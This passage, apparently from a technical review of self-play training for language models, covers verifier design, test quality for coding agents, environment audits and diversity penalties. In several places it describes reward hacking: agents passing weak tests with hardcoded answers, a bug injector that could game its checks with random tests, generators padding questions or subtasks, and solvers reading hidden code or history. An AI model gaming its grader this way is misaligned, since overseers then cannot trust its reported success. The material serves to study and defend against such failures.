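The main safeguard is a filter that keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Huang and colleagues suspect that the other half contains more "answer leakage," where the hint states the solution. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the lower half raised the average score from 33.95 to 34.96, compared with 34.04 for the upper half and 34.65 for all the pairs. These differences are in the expected direction, but Huang and colleagues describe them as modest. Other rules remove hinted answers that are much longer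 than the original, that repeat themselves or that begin by copying the request. Each rule guards against a known failure of such training, much as the Guide's rubric did for theorems.

As in *Survive or Collapse*, the filter doesn't affect the generator's reward. Here the generator even gets its highest rewards for the pairs that the filter discards, because those have the highest δ.

After two rounds, the Qwen model's average score had risen by 1.5 points and that of a Llama model of the same size by 1.1. Four of the seven scores in this average come from versions of a single instruction-following benchmark, so that skill has a lot of weight. R-Zero's averages ended below those of the untrained models, but with the Qwen model it scored higher than G-Zero on both mathematics exams.

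G-Zero also raised the Qwen model's mathematics scores, by 5.2 points on one exam and 0.7 on the other, although fewer than 10% of the training pairs involved mathematics. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason more deeply from open-ended tasks. It may instead have learned to lay out its work and finish its answers properly, since training on only 100 pairs produced 40% of the first round's gain. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by less than a point on the same exams.

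Training used no judge, but in the evaluation a large Qwen model scored the responses on AlpacaEval. The Llama model gained 3.7 points and the smaller Qwen model lost 0.5. If the solver had picked up a style that judges happen to score highly, it would have shown up as an improvement on this test.

The typical δ rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues read this as healthy competition, in which a stronger solver forces the generator to write more informative hints. But a generator that had learned to write hints like "Reply in Latin" would produce the same rise. Comparing a sample of hinted and unhinted answers by hand would show which explanation is right.

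## Writing tests and environments for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands and to read and edit files, and it uses each result to choose its next step. Many different edits can fix the same bug, so a stored answer is little use for grading, and the grader has to examine what the agent leaves behind.

The generator therefore has to supply a starting state (such as a folder of code or a shop's order database), an instruction, and tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. It usually adds a reference solution to show that the task is possible. In *SKT* (2026), a pipeline that writes tasks for practicing packaged skills, the generator also supplies an isolated runtime and its settings, so every attempt runs under the same conditions.

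### Weak and overstrict tests

Suppose the instruction is "Write second_largest(xs), which returns the second-largest distinct value in a list and raises a ValueError if there isn't one." A solver submits the program below, and the generator has written two tests:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

def test_weak():
    assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7

def test_overstrict():
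    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="need two distinct values"):
        second_largest([5, 5])
```

The program is wrong because it returns 9 instead of 7 for the list [9, 9, 7]. The weak test accepts it because the test's list has no repeated values. The overstrict test requires an error message that isn't in the instruction, so it rejects a correct program whose message is "no second value".

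If the task has only the weak test, the wrong program gets the same reward as a correct one, so the solver has no incentive to handle repeated values. If the task has only the overstrict test and one of eight correct attempts happens to use the expected message, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the solver learns to guess the test author's wording. If no attempt uses the message, all eight get zero reward and the solver learns nothing from them.

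Real tests have the same faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on a private function the instruction never names. Another set of tests accepts a patch (a set of edits to the code) that ignores one of a function's arguments.

### Four routine checks

A pipeline can catch many bad tasks by running their tests on solutions whose correct marks are known. The reference solution should pass. *SKT* keeps a task only if its reference solution gets full marks in a clean workspace containing only the task's inputs, which removes impossible tasks and tests that crash. The untouched starting state should fail, because otherwise an agent could succeed by doing nothing. Known wrong solutions should fail too. The program above would expose the weak test if someone thought to include it. Repeated runs on the same solution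 should give the same mark, which they may not if the test depends on timing or random numbers.

The overstrict test passes all four checks. The same person probably wrote the test and the reference solution, so the solution uses the expected message and passes. An empty function and wrong programs fail, and repeated runs give the same result. Only a second correct solution, written from the instruction alone, would reveal the fault, and someone would have to judge that it was correct.

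### What the checks removed in Self-Challenging Agents

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding such checks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model explored simulated settings, including an online shop and an airline's booking service, and then wrote tasks for itself. When a task needed only an instruction and tests that ran, 47.7% of the drafts qualified. That fell to 9.5% when the model also had to supply an example solution that passed the tests, and to 5.2% when it had to supply three failure cases that the tests rejected as well.

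One researcher read 50 of the solver's attempts at shop tasks from each version. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but it also increased the number of attempts that earned a reward without doing what the instruction asked. Few drafts had tests that accept almost anything, sometimes even no action, but an example solution nearly always passes such tests. This filter therefore increased their share of the remaining tasks, much as a filter for hard problems can increase the share of wrong answer keys. The generator's weights never changed, so it had not learned to exploit the filter.

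With the failure cases added, the researcher found no undeserved rewards, although 50 attempts are too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Many attempts still failed because the instruction left something out. For example, one instruction was to return "one of my latest orders", but the tests accepted only one particular order. Zhou and colleagues leave this problem of overstrict tests open.

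Training on 800 of the tasks raised the model's average success on existing agent benchmarks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, which wrote tasks without exploring first and used the same small model as judge, reached only 12.9%. The two methods were much closer, at 32.2% and 30.1%, when the small model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model's attempts at the tasks. That training used every attempt, passed or failed, so grading mistakes could not harm the results.

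### Training a model to write tests

Failure cases written by the generator cover only the mistakes it can predict. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a test writer using the real mistakes a solver makes during training. A single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each programming problem, and the system runs every program against every test.

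The researchers point out that rewarding any test that all the correct programs pass would encourage trivial tests that accept everything. They instead reward a test by the number of wrong programs it rejects, provided all the correct programs pass. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs the test accepts.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts all 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones earns 7. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts 3 wrong ones earns −3. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything earns 0.

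The reward is based on an estimate of

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀,

where p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, p₀₁ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. The researchers prove that if μ is positive, counting passed tests will almost always rank a correct program above a wrong one once there are enough tests. The proof treats the tests as independent. They aren't if the model has misread the problem and repeats its mistake in most of them.

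In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the new reward produced better tests than the simple one, reducing p₀₀ from 14.7% to 9.1%. But wrong programs still passed correct tests 36.5% of the time (p₀₁), compared with 42.2% under the simple reward.

The training requires no reference solutions, but it does require existing tests to determine which programs count as correct. When Wang and colleagues used a trained 4-billion-parameter tester to write the tests for training another model, that model improved about as much as it did with the ground-truth tests.

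### Self-play on injected bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, from Meta, applies self-play to whole software projects. A single 32-billion-parameter model acts as both the generator, which the paper calls the injector, and the solver. The injector breaks working code, and the solver repairs it.

The injector submits a patch that introduces the bug and a second patch that weakens the project's tests so they no longer detect it. It also submits a list of test files, a script to run them and a program to read the results. The solver receives the broken code and the second patch in reverse, which shows the test conditions it must restore. Showing the solver these conditions avoids one cause of overstrict tests. The solver gets no written description of the bug, because the researchers consider free text hard to check automatically.

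The original code is the reference solution and must pass a minimum number of tests. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. Some of these failing tests must pass again after the second patch weakens them.

Another check restores each altered file separately. If the injector breaks a discount calculation and also renames a variable in an unrelated file, restoring the unrelated file doesn't make any failing test pass, so the system rejects the proposal. The check can also reject a legitimate bug. If faults in two files each make the same tests fail, those tests will still fail when either file is restored alone.

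An invalid proposal earns −1, which is less than any valid bug earns. A valid bug earns −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes it, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solve rate. A bug that the solver fixes in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it fixes in six earns −0.35.

The paper predicts that a sufficiently capable injector could still defeat the checks. It could write tests that fail at random and set the failure rate to whatever earns the most reward. Requiring repeated runs to agree wouldn't prevent this, because a test can base its result on the exact text of the submission. Each submission would then get the same result every time, but equally good submissions could get different results. The injector could also satisfy the reference-solution check by making the tests always pass the original code. These strategies are theoretical, and the paper suggests that a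 model unaware of how it is being trained may never find them.

In practice, when the prompt only asked for a bug, the injector tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned little from them. Prompts that asked the injector to delete large amounts of code or to reverse past changes to the project trained the solver better. Because changing the prompt helped, the trivial bugs probably aren't evidence that the injector had learned to exploit its reward.

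The pipeline also has to prevent the solver from cheating. It deletes the project's version history, where the solver might find the original code, and restores the listed test files before grading, in case the solver has edited them.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It outperformed training on human-written tasks throughout. Rewarding the injector only for passing the checks, regardless of the solve rate, worked almost as well. Difficulty rewards also had modest benefits in other short runs.

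In *SWE-growth* (2026), a follow-up, a teacher model also attempts the bugs. In one example, the solver fixed a bug in two of four attempts and the teacher fixed it in all four. A gap like this is some evidence that a bug tests skill, because randomly failing tests would give the teacher no advantage. But if the tests failed half the time by chance, the teacher would still pass all four attempts about one time in 16.

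### Grading subtasks in Explorer-Zero

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) grades agents without written tests and gives credit for partial success. Its generator explores an environment, such as a simulated household or a set of apps, announces a task and carries it out. The generator can declare a subtask whenever it completes a meaningful step, and the system saves the changes made to the environment so far. The system also saves the final state. As with Alice and Bob, the generator shows that the task is feasible by doing it.

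The solver sees only the written instruction. If its final state matches the saved one, it gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtask states that it reached at any point. This partial credit matters most for hard tasks. A solver that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time, and it then learns nothing from pass-or-fail grading. With partial credit, an attempt that reached half the subtask states still gets a higher reward than one that reached none.

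Partial credit can also give a failed attempt full reward, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In one generated task, the generator took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, declared the cooling as the only subtask and put the plate back. Under the reward formula, a solver that cools the plate but never puts it back earns 1/1, the same as for finishing the task.

Comparing states raises the same problem as comparing error messages. A strict comparison would reject a solver that moved apple 2 when the generator had moved apple 1, so the household version ignores such numbers. The app version compares only the apps that the generator changed and the instruction mentions, so an agent could make an unwanted change in another app and still pass.

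The generator's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A,

where s is the solve rate, K the number of subtasks and A the number of different kinds of action it used. The difficulty part never exceeds 1, so four subtasks are worth more than ideal difficulty, which gives the generator a reason to invent unnecessary ones. The validity filter rejects repeated subtasks, but only if they record the same change in similar words.

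The average number of subtasks in the app environment rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. Liu and colleagues traced the generator's steps and found that a larger share contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks, which is good evidence against widespread padding. The generator still produced some poor subtasks. In one late example, it declared logging in as a subtask, which its prompt prohibited. It also declared that it had created a playlist and added songs before it had added any, so the saved state was an empty playlist.

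The filter also requires the final instruction to mention only apps or objects the generator encountered. The filter's acceptance rate rose from about 45% to 80% during training. Invalid tasks receive no reward, so the generator could increase its reward by learning these rules.

The table shows success rates on benchmarks with human-written tasks. The household and science results are for a 4-billion-parameter model, and the app results are for a 30-billion-parameter one.

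| Tasks used for training | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |

Without subtasks, the larger model reached only 45.8% on the app tasks. But removing subtasks changes both the tasks the generator writes and the rewards the solver receives, so the experiment can't show which change accounts for the difference.

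### Audits of training environments

Model-written environments often contain impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by language models could be completed within a limited number of steps. Rule-based checks caught simple structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through.

*T1* (2026) used a language model to audit 15,000 synthesized tasks for command-line agents. The model accepted 39%, called 22% borderline and rejected 39%. Grounds for rejection included hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution and tests too weak to confirm that the agent had achieved the goal. The developers then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and repeated the audit. These figures depend on the auditing model's judgment and do not directly measure how many tasks were faulty.

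*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined what weak tests had let through. SWE-smith is a collection of real software projects with artificially inserted bugs and model-written descriptions. Its developers released 5,016 successful attempts that they had used to train an agent. Rajan took 873 that differed from the reference fix and ran both versions on the same inputs. For 19.4% of the 873, the two versions behaved differently on an input that the description covers. Most of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, but a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong.

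A second model also reviewed the cases. Both models marked 6.4% of the attempts as wrong, and 10.5% were marked wrong by at least one. No person labeled any of them, and the 12 projects were not a random sample. Some of the wrong fixes checked for the tests' inputs and returned hardcoded answers, while others left out a security check or part of the required work. All of these attempts had been selected using the tests as examples for the agent to imitate.

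Developers' own reports describe exploits and errors together. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of its environments before training, but found that the model's pursuit of the rewards tested them more thoroughly. It reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. These fixes are not a count of exploits, because some environments had revealed the answer, for example by leaving the original fix in a project's version history, while others were broken. The broken ones included 982 tasks in TMax-15K that lacked programs they needed, about 7% of the 14,600 tasks that *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) lists for that collection.

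*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "substantial filtering" of tasks that a model could exploit. Some synthetic tasks asked the agent to work with a program whose contents it wasn't supposed to know, but the agent could open the program and figure out how it worked. The developers found such problems by reviewing both the tasks and real attempts at them.

### Comparison with human-written tests

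Tests that people wrote for real software can be just as unreliable when a pipeline reuses them to grade agents. In 2026, OpenAI published audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which both draw their tasks from human-written code. According to Rajan, the first audit found that at least 59.4% of 138 tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen those tasks because models often failed them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had this fault, the overall rate would be about 16%. The second audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

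Human programmers wrote these tests to check one fix, not every possible one. Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in SWE-Gym, a training collection built from human-written code and tests. Two language models examined each test condition and, where one looked too strict, wrote an alternative fix that followed the instruction. A condition counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the instruction. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that rejected correct work. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because two researchers who checked 45 suspicious conditions agreed with the models on only 33.

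Weak tests were common among human-written tests too. On a cleaned set of 512 tasks, 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. This rate can't be compared directly with SWE-smith's, because the two audits used different solvers and different definitions of a wrong patch.

Overly strict tests measurably harmed training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs.

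Discarding the tasks that the model never solved did not produce this gain, although 74% of them had overly strict tests that the researchers could not repair. The model earned almost no reward on those tasks, so they had little effect on training. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved harmed training more, because its reward on them depended partly on whether it guessed an unstated requirement.

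Strengthening the weak tests made no detectable difference. But the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches, so the experiment can't show how much reliable tests would improve training. Rajan also cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed the score by only 0.20 points.

Language models do not yet repair tests reliably. Rajan prompted one to write new tests that would reject known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the reference fix. Another model's claims that a new test blocked a wrong patch were false in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch catches these errors. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data.

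When a test is too strict, it is often easier to change the instruction than the test. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement without revealing the solution, then audited the task again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed, but on those tasks the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. On one task, adding one sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

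## Keeping problems varied and useful over a long run

A problem can be valid, correctly graded and suitably difficult and still be worthless because the solver has already practiced a hundred others like it. Checks on individual problems can't detect this, because each problem is fine on its own.

Repetition also reduces the training signal, since GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. With eight attempts at a question and a probability of success q, the chance of a mixture is 1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8, which is 99% when q is 0.5, 34% when q is 0.95 and 8% when q is 0.99. A type of question that the solver gets right half the time is excellent practice at first, but once the solver has mastered it, nearly all further questions of that type provide no training signal.

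### Repetition that a penalty misses

*R-Zero* penalizes repetition by grouping similar questions in a batch into clusters, using BLEU, a score for how many short sequences of words two texts share. Each question's penalty is the fraction of the batch that falls in its cluster. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that the generator can keep this penalty low while its questions become more and more alike.

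One reason is that the penalty covers only one batch. Suppose a generator has 64 question templates and writes two questions from each, for a batch of 128. Every cluster holds 2 of the 128 questions, so each penalty is below 0.02. The generator can reuse the same 64 templates in every later batch without the penalty rising.

The penalty also compares wording, whereas the solver learns from the reasoning. These two invented questions share no phrase longer than "how many":

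- A parking lot holds 20 vehicles. Motorcycles have 2 wheels, cars have 4, and there are 56 wheels in total. How many cars are there?
- Maya spent $127 on 35 stamps, some costing $3 and the rest $5. At the higher price, how many did she buy?

The same function solves both:

```python
def solver(n1, n2, n3, n4):
    return (n2 - n1 * n3) / (n4 - n3)
```

A solver computes (56 − 20 × 2) / (4 − 2) = 8 cars for the parking lot and (127 − 35 × 3) / (5 − 3) = 11 for the stamps. If it can answer one of these questions, it has little to learn from the other.

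Li and colleagues measure this kind of similarity by having a coding model translate each question into such a function, with generic variable names that remove the story. Another model converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the solutions are. In a run of R-Zero, the repetition penalty fell from round to round while this similarity rose both among questions in the same round and between new questions and earlier ones.

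As a further check, GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. It marked 71% of R-Zero's questions as duplicates early in the run and 84% later. Both figures are probably too high, because the prompt told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, and it counted any two problems with the same core method as duplicates. The rise is also hard to interpret because the collection of earlier questions grows every round, so new questions would have closer matches even if the generator's output were as varied as before.

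### What a memory of earlier questions gained

R-Diverse stores the embeddings of questions from every round and subtracts this penalty from the generator's reward:

½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

Here m is the new question's similarity to the closest earlier question, and a is its average similarity to all of them. A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.45 loses 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is more than half of the maximum difficulty reward (0.5). The average matters because a question can differ from each earlier question and still belong to a type that the generator has used heavily. R-Diverse also compares questions within each batch by their solutions instead of their wording, and it fills 30% of the solver's training set with earlier questions so that the solver doesn't forget them.

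With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Over the same two rounds, R-Zero fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5 after five rounds, compared with 53.1 for R-Zero. GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%, even though the collection of earlier questions grew here too.

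The improvement was less steady than the averages suggest. Between the third and fourth rounds, the smaller model's score on the AIME 2025 exam rose from 6.3 to 16.0. Without that exam, its average would have fallen by half a point in the fourth round, though by the fifth it would still have been 1.4 points higher than in the third. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

Removing the memory lowered the final score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of solutions lowered it to 50.5. If these are also fifth-round scores, either remedy alone prevented most of R-Zero's decline. R-Diverse still uses majority votes as answer keys, so its results support the view that wrong keys were not the main cause of the decline. This evidence is inconclusive, because more varied questions may also have had more accurate keys.

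More varied questions aren't necessarily valid. Li and colleagues use five number-theory problems, one from each round, to illustrate how questions become more sophisticated, but the first and last are impossible. The first asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The last asks for a number n where φ(n), a standard function in number theory, leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of n. One of those divisors is always 1, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime.

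A generator could also learn to exploit the comparison of solutions. For example, it could add an irrelevant calculation to an old question, which changes the solution without requiring a new skill. Once the reward includes a similarity score, a fall in that score is therefore weak evidence that the problems have become more varied.

### Blocking random words

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's reward unchanged and restricts which tokens it can use. In the stronger version of the method, each token, apart from a few that the format requires, has a 25% chance of being unavailable in a given batch, and the selection is redrawn for every batch. If a template the generator often uses depends on ten of these tokens, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches (0.75^10). The generator therefore can't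 rely on the template, although it may sometimes express the same mathematics in other words.

Dineen and colleagues tested this in R-Zero's setup, but took the solver's answer key from the generator's own answers instead of a majority vote. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with dropout and 39.4% without it, over three runs, compared with 38.9% before any training. However, two small competition benchmarks accounted for about 3.1 points of the 4.4-point difference between training with and without dropout, and on one of them the score without dropout had a standard error of 7.7 points.

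Smaller models benefited less. For a 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% of tokens raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. When an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver, dropout lowered the average by 1.4 points.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that dropout improved the problems themselves. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3%, and the other averaged 38.2%. Wrong answer keys probably don't explain this gap, but the number of questions might. In another check, dropout produced 325 correct questions of suitable difficulty, compared with 163 without it.

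The runs without dropout deteriorated almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, a measure called "mean difficulty" rose from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger model. Despite its name, this appears to be the share of the solver's answers that agree, so the rise means that the questions became too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of the questions had an agreement rate between 30% and 70%, compared with 17.6% with dropout. The overlap in wording and the share of questions that differed in meaning from all earlier ones barely changed, so a team tracking only those two measures would have missed the problem.

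Dropout didn't solve the problem of wrong answers. With or without it, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

### Anchoring the generator with human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a method that gives the generator human-written examples to draw on besides its own weights. Before the generator writes each question, R-Few shows it between zero and five examples, chosen at random from a sample of 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web. The solver also trains on the sample, and R-Few selects questions of middling difficulty from both the human-written and the generated ones.

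An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 5% sample averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full collection. The 1% sample, about 2,300 questions, gave 55.1. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the 5% sample gave 50.7, well below the 54.3 from the full collection.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from anchoring the generator, because the solver also practiced on the human questions and no experiment removed them from one role while keeping them in the other. R-Few also gives the generator a short period of supervised training. Omitting this lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1, according to the published table.

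Yu and colleagues also show that a measure of variety can be misleading. They counted distinct pairs of adjacent words in the generated questions. R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered. But by then the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. They regard the added length as reward hacking, which is plausible because padding two similar questions with different details makes their wording overlap less and so reduces the repetition penalty. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety.

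All three teams tested their remedies mainly on R-Zero with the same two base models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to other forms of self-play. The teams also used different benchmarks and settings, so we can't tell which remedy works best.

### The argument that self-play needs new information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why these runs stall. It argues that a model keeps improving only if each round of generated data contains more "learnable information" than the last.

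Their definition treats learning as compression. For data X, consider every program P that a model of limited size and computing time could implement, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, which captures the patterns in the data. The second is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program can't predict. The length of the best program is the amount of learnable information, also called epiplexity. A thousand near-copies of one question contain little to learn, and so does a list of coin flips, because each needs only a short program. The program leaves little unpredicted in the near-copies and almost everything unpredicted in the coin flips.

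In practice, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data, add up its prediction errors during the first pass, and subtract the errors the trained model makes on the same data. If the errors total 900 bits at first and 400 bits after training, the estimate is 500 bits. They measured the estimate during a small self-play run based on *Absolute Zero* and found that it fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

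That experiment shows that one pipeline doesn't meet their condition, but not that meeting the condition would produce lasting improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't yet widely validated and that not all learnable information is useful. For example, problems about a made-up game with elaborate rules could contain a lot of learnable information without helping the solver at anything else.

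Liu and colleagues also argue that a closed loop is limited by what the model's weights already contain. The model can still improve, because computation can turn information it has but can't use into something it can learn. For instance, a generator can easily multiply two large primes and ask the solver to find them from the product, even if the generator is no better at factoring than the solver. But they expect the loop to eventually need outside material, which the model should choose to suit its current weaknesses. The human examples in R-Few and the documents in *SPICE* supply such material, but neither system lets the model decide what to look for.

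### Model collapse and external checkers

Li and colleagues link the short-lived gains of self-play to model collapse, citing a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each model in a series trains on the previous one's output. Suppose 1% of a model's output concerns some rare topic, and the next model trains on 200 samples. The chance that none of the samples mentions the topic is 13%, and if the next model never learns about it, later models can't recover it.

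Errors also accumulate. As a simple case, suppose each model learns only an average, which it estimates from N samples of the previous model's output. If the samples have variance σ², each generation adds σ²/N to the expected squared error, which reaches tσ²/N after t generations.

A common reply is that developers don't have to throw the original data away. If each generation in this example averages all the samples collected so far, including the originals, its own batch makes up only 1/t of the total. The expected squared error is then

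(σ²/N)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/N. After ten generations, the error is about 1.5 times that of the first generation if the developers keep everything, and 10 times if they keep only the latest batch. Keeping the data limits the damage in this case, but it doesn't make the tenth model better than the first.

Self-play with an external checker is different because the solver trains only on the outputs that the checker accepts, rather than on an ordinary sample of its own output. Suppose a solver proves a theorem in one of 20 attempts. Training on all 20 would leave its success rate at about 5%, but training on the one proof that Lean accepts makes similar proofs more likely. The solver can improve without any original data because the checker adds information about which attempts are correct. R-Zero uses a majority vote, which adds no such information, so it is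 closer to the conditions for model collapse.

However, a checker can't keep the problems varied. Lean accepted the long "or" statements and the renamed copies of old theorems because their proofs were correct.

### When a generator keeps reaching new theorems

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that a loop with a reliable checker can keep growing under certain assumptions. They treat theorems as points in a network that links theorems of similar difficulty. In each round, the solver trains on theorems with known proofs. The generator then picks a random neighbor of each of these theorems, and the system keeps the neighbors that the solver can prove.

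The result depends on five assumptions:

- The run starts with a supply of theorems with known proofs.
- After training, the solver proves each theorem with a probability of at least p, except for a fraction ε of the training distribution.
- Its probability of success differs by at most p/2 between linked theorems, so it has a reasonable chance of proving the neighbors of what it already knows.
- The generator can find all the neighbors of any theorem.
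- The network is infinite and has no bottlenecks. If every link counts once for each theorem it touches, at least a fraction 1/κ of the count for any finite group must come from links that lead out of the group.

If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems that the solver can prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

For instance, if the network branches like a tree and every theorem has four neighbors, κ is 2 and ε must be below 12.5%. With ε at 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round.

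The last assumption fails if the theorems form a chain. Only two links lead out of the stretch the solver has mastered, however long it is, so the number of new theorems per round can't grow. Chen and Li illustrate their network with a family of theorems from cryptography, which shows what a link can look like. But these theorems form a closed ring, so the growth result doesn't apply to them.

A trained language model may also violate the fourth assumption. The generator in the proof chooses neighbors by a fixed random rule and earns no reward, so reward cannot push it to reuse the same templates. Training can make a real generator stop writing some kinds of neighbor, which is the loss of variety that the other papers report.

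Even when all five assumptions hold, the result guarantees only a growing number of theorems, and Chen and Li note that these could be ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a separate measure of variety, the number of theorems within a few links of one that the solver can prove. A solver that knows six theorems spread across two clusters can reach more new ones than a solver whose six all lie in one cluster. The proposed generator favors neighbors from which further random steps would spread out widely. Using this in practice would require a good map of which theorems are related, and Chen and Li suggest training a model to produce embeddings for it.

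### Warning signs

The table lists measurements that can reveal a decline, along with reasons why each might look healthy when it shouldn't.

| Measurement | What a change indicates | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to questions from earlier rounds | A rise suggests that the generator is reusing old patterns | Comparing questions only within a batch, or only by their wording |
| Similarity of the solutions, translated into code | A rise suggests that different stories exercise the same skill | Irrelevant extra steps, especially if the reward includes this measure |
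| Number of distinct word pairs | A fall suggests that the wording is becoming repetitive | Longer questions, which contain more distinct pairs |
| Length of questions, or the share with one construction, such as "or" | A rapid rise suggests padding or a favorite template | A fixed length limit, or a template that nobody thought to count |
| Share of questions in the target range of difficulty | A fall suggests that the questions have become too easy or too hard | Ambiguous questions, which can look moderately difficult |
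| Share of answer keys that a stronger model confirms | A fall suggests that training increasingly rewards wrong answers | Mistakes that both models make |
| Solver's reward minus its accuracy on a hand-marked sample | A growing gap suggests that the solver is gaming the grader | A sample that no longer resembles the current questions |
| Estimated learnable information | A fall suggests that the data contains fewer new patterns for the solver to learn | Complicated patterns that are useless outside the training problems |
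| Accuracy on outside problems with known answers | A fall suggests that training has begun to harm the solver | Averages in which a gain on one test offsets losses on others |

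## Writing a benchmark with a language model

A wrong answer key in a benchmark affects every published score, whereas one in a training set spoils only a few updates among thousands. There is usually no better test to reveal the benchmark's error. Teams still write many benchmarks with language models. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% included items generated by language models.

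### From a definition to a finished test

Bean and colleagues advise developers to start by defining the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. The items should then represent the whole range of tasks the definition covers. Their example of an unrepresentative sample is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A language model given AIME problems as examples will probably write problems with easy numbers too.

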